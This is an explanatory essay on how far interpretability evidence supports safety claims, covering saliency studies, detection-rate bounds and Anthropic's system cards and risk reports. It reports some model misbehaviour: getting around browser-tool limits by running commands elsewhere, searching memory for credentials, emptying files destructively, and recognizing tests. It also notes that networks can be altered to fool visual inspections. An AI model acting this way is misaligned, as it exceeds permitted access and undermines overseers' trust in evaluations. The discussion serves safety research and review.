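A safety reviewer often needs to find a fault that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help find such faults. They trained networks to rely on a misleading cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. To confirm this reliance, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed the network as faulty if more than 85% of those images moved to the class associated with the cue. For a normal network, that share had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

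They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of the participants were warned about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings for faulty networks.

| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced a prediction | 3 | 3 |
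| Scores for how much named concepts mattered | 3 | 2 |

Even without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty network. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so those images didn't help them tell the two networks apart.

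*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may reveal unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a reviewer can look at an explanation of a faulty network and not recognize the fault. They didn't test feature visualization, so their result doesn't show that it would fail.

### From what a picture looks like to what the network uses

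A unit whose visualization looks like a hospital tag may respond to tags and still have almost no influence on the diagnosis. Saliency maps can mislead in a similar way. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal networks X-rays with a tag, the maps often highlighted the tag, although these networks didn't rely on it.

Removing the marked part of the image and measuring the output is a more direct check, but the method of removal matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In a malignant example, all the maps made for a specific class marked the lesion, so a doctor might have found them equally convincing. The researchers then removed patches of each scan, starting with those a map marked as most important, and averaged the network's confidence across the removals. A lower average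 means the map marked patches the network relied on.

Excluding the patches from the network's computation gave scores of 0.336 for the two best methods, 0.447 for the worst, and 0.512 for a random order. Painting the patches black instead gave every method a score between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order 0.355. The black patches were darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the network wherever they were. A test that used only black patches would have found almost no difference between a good map and a random one.

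To support the claim that a network uses X, a researcher should therefore change X in realistic images and measure how often the network's answer changes. In a simple example, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag and counted the changed answers. An equally large change elsewhere in the image serves as a control. To show that a particular unit carries the effect, the researcher also has to change that unit's activation and check whether the answer changes.

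### From no picture of X to no X

Suppose a network has 10,000 units. A researcher draws 100 at random, makes a picture of each, and finds none that looks harmful. If a share p of all units is harmful and a picture always reveals a harmful unit, the chance of finding none is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3%, or 300 units.

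Now suppose that a picture reveals a harmful unit only with probability d. The chance of finding none among n units becomes (1 − dp)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

With d = 0.5, the bound doubles to about 6%, or 600 units. The next table shows how many harmful units a clean result can't rule out, assuming the method misses each one independently.

| Units inspected | Every harmful unit revealed | Half revealed | One in ten revealed |
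|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 | about 600 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | about 30 | about 60 | about 300 |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 4 | 28 |

(The formula is for small samples. For the larger ones, the table allows for the fact that the researcher never draws the same unit twice.)

Inspecting more units helps, but it can't make up for a method that misses some harmful units. If only one of 10,000 units is harmful and pictures reveal half of such units, someone who inspects all 10,000 still has a 50% chance of missing it. Repeating the method won't help if it misses the same kinds of unit every time.

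To claim that X is absent, researchers need an estimate of the method's detection rate, d. They can get one by planting known features and counting how many the method recovers. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, d was at most about 0.5 for every method, and it could easily be lower for a fault that developed on its own. Without an estimate of d, a report should say only that the researchers looked at 100 random units with a given method and recognized nothing harmful.

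### From the inspected units to the whole network

The bound also holds only if the units are drawn at random. If a researcher picks the 100 units with the clearest pictures, the result gives no bound on the other 9,900. A random draw from one layer gives a bound for that layer only.

Even a perfect picture of every unit might not reveal a fault that units produce together, because each may look harmless on its own. For example, if 1,000 units each add 0.01 to the score for a wrong answer, they raise it by 10, though none of them stands out.

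One check is to switch off all the units that supposedly explain a behaviour and see whether it continues. If it does, other parts of the network can produce it. If it stops, the researcher should repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen units, in case damage of that size would stop it anyway. A claim that the whole network is safe also needs tests of the network's overall behaviour, because no set of pictures shows how the units interact.

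### From familiar inputs to new conditions

A network that relies on a hospital tag can behave normally on every X-ray without one. Tests at a hospital that doesn't use tags would therefore not reveal how the network behaves at one that does. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation by comparing maps from faulty and normal networks on images without such a cue, and concluded that a reviewer could not reliably detect the fault from the maps.

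Feature visualization has an advantage here because an optimizer can produce an image unlike any in the researcher's collection. But the image with the highest activation may not contain the rare cue that matters, such as the fork that made a network output "cicada".

To extend a claim to new conditions, researchers should collect inputs from those conditions and repeat the checks on them, including the check that uses photographs from the unit's whole range of activations. If they can't collect them, they should limit the claim to the conditions they tested and monitor the system in use. Further training can change what a unit does, so they need to repeat the important checks on the final version of the model.

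### Internal evidence in safety documents

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and some now include evidence from inside the model. In its system card for the language model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using sparse-autoencoder features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour. Its 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives more detail and lists five recurring methods, none of which synthesizes images. The figures show feature labels, activations on particular words, and the text passages that activate each feature most.

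These figures share some weaknesses with image visualizations. The top passages show only a feature's strongest activations, and automatic labels can score well even for features of a language model with random weights. Readers may also take a label such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" to mean much more than "active on passages about guilt". Anthropic reports that the feature with this label was active when the model had no tool to delete files and emptied them instead.

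Anthropic used the features mainly to find training transcripts worth reading:

1. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour by comparing pairs of contrasting texts.
2. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline removed groups in which a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as when the model was only reading about the concept.
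4. People read the most worrying groups.

The last two steps are essential. Each feature would flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, so 50 independent features would flag about 40% of them. A flag is therefore only a reason to read the transcript. In one flagged episode, the transcript shows that the model got around the limits of its browser tools by opening another program and running commands there, and this evidence doesn't depend on what the features mean.

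Anthropic also tested some features by changing them. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this feature made the model stop and refuse more often, not act more recklessly as the label might suggest. Weakening it also reduced the search, but in that case the model didn't consider the risky route at all. The label described the topic well, but nobody could have predicted the feature's effect from it.

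Anthropic had two kinds of evidence linking emotion directions to destructive actions. Strengthening the directions for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and these directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts. Adding random directions of the same length would be a useful further control, because any large change to the activations might affect behaviour.

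The card also examines whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic trained a model to describe Claude's activations in words, and warns that this model can invent details. Based on these descriptions and what Claude wrote, 7.6% of Claude's turns in simulated audits showed awareness of being evaluated, usually without Claude mentioning it. As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of ordinary internal use and found signs of this awareness in only about 0.3% of turns, so the method doesn't find it everywhere. However, a second detector agreed with the method only weakly, and both flagged all four examples in the card, so these may look more convincing than a typical case.

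When Anthropic suppressed the directions related to this awareness in an earlier version, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. This result is direct evidence that good behaviour in a test may not fully carry over to other conditions.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that models, acting on their own, will contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and lists an assessment based partly on interpretability as one of Anthropic's four general arguments against sabotage risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again relies on such an assessment and argues that severe, unknown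 misalignment (behaviour or goals that conflict with the developer's intentions) is unlikely to be present throughout a model. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. As with the unknown detection rate d, finding no severe misalignment is reassuring only to the extent that the methods would have found it.

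The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers judged an argument with many parts, so their verdict isn't specifically about feature labels. The review still shows that outsiders can agree with a conclusion about risk and find the evidence about alignment inadequate.

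### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Anthropic's flagged transcripts suggest a good defence of visualizations. A picture used only to decide where to look doesn't have to be accurate every time, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. Pictures are also easy to make, and one may suggest a cue that nobody had considered, such as the arms attached to dumbbells. Researchers can then test that cue directly. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualizations to explore rather than to confirm.

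A picture can also be part of a strong argument if the other evidence has different weaknesses. Suppose a researcher first gives odds of 1 to 10 that a network relies on hospital tags. A tag-like picture is three times as likely if it does, a matching set of photographs five times, and a change in the answer after adding a tag ten times. If these three results are independent, the odds become

(1/10) × 3 × 5 × 10 = 15

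or 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the photographs add nothing because they share the picture's weaknesses, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show that weak evidence can contribute to a well-supported claim, and that counting the same evidence twice can make a claim look much safer than it is.

This reasoning applies only if nobody has tried to deceive the reviewer. People can alter a network to make its visualizations misleading. An outside reviewer with reason to distrust a developer should therefore give the pictures little weight and test the network's behaviour directly.
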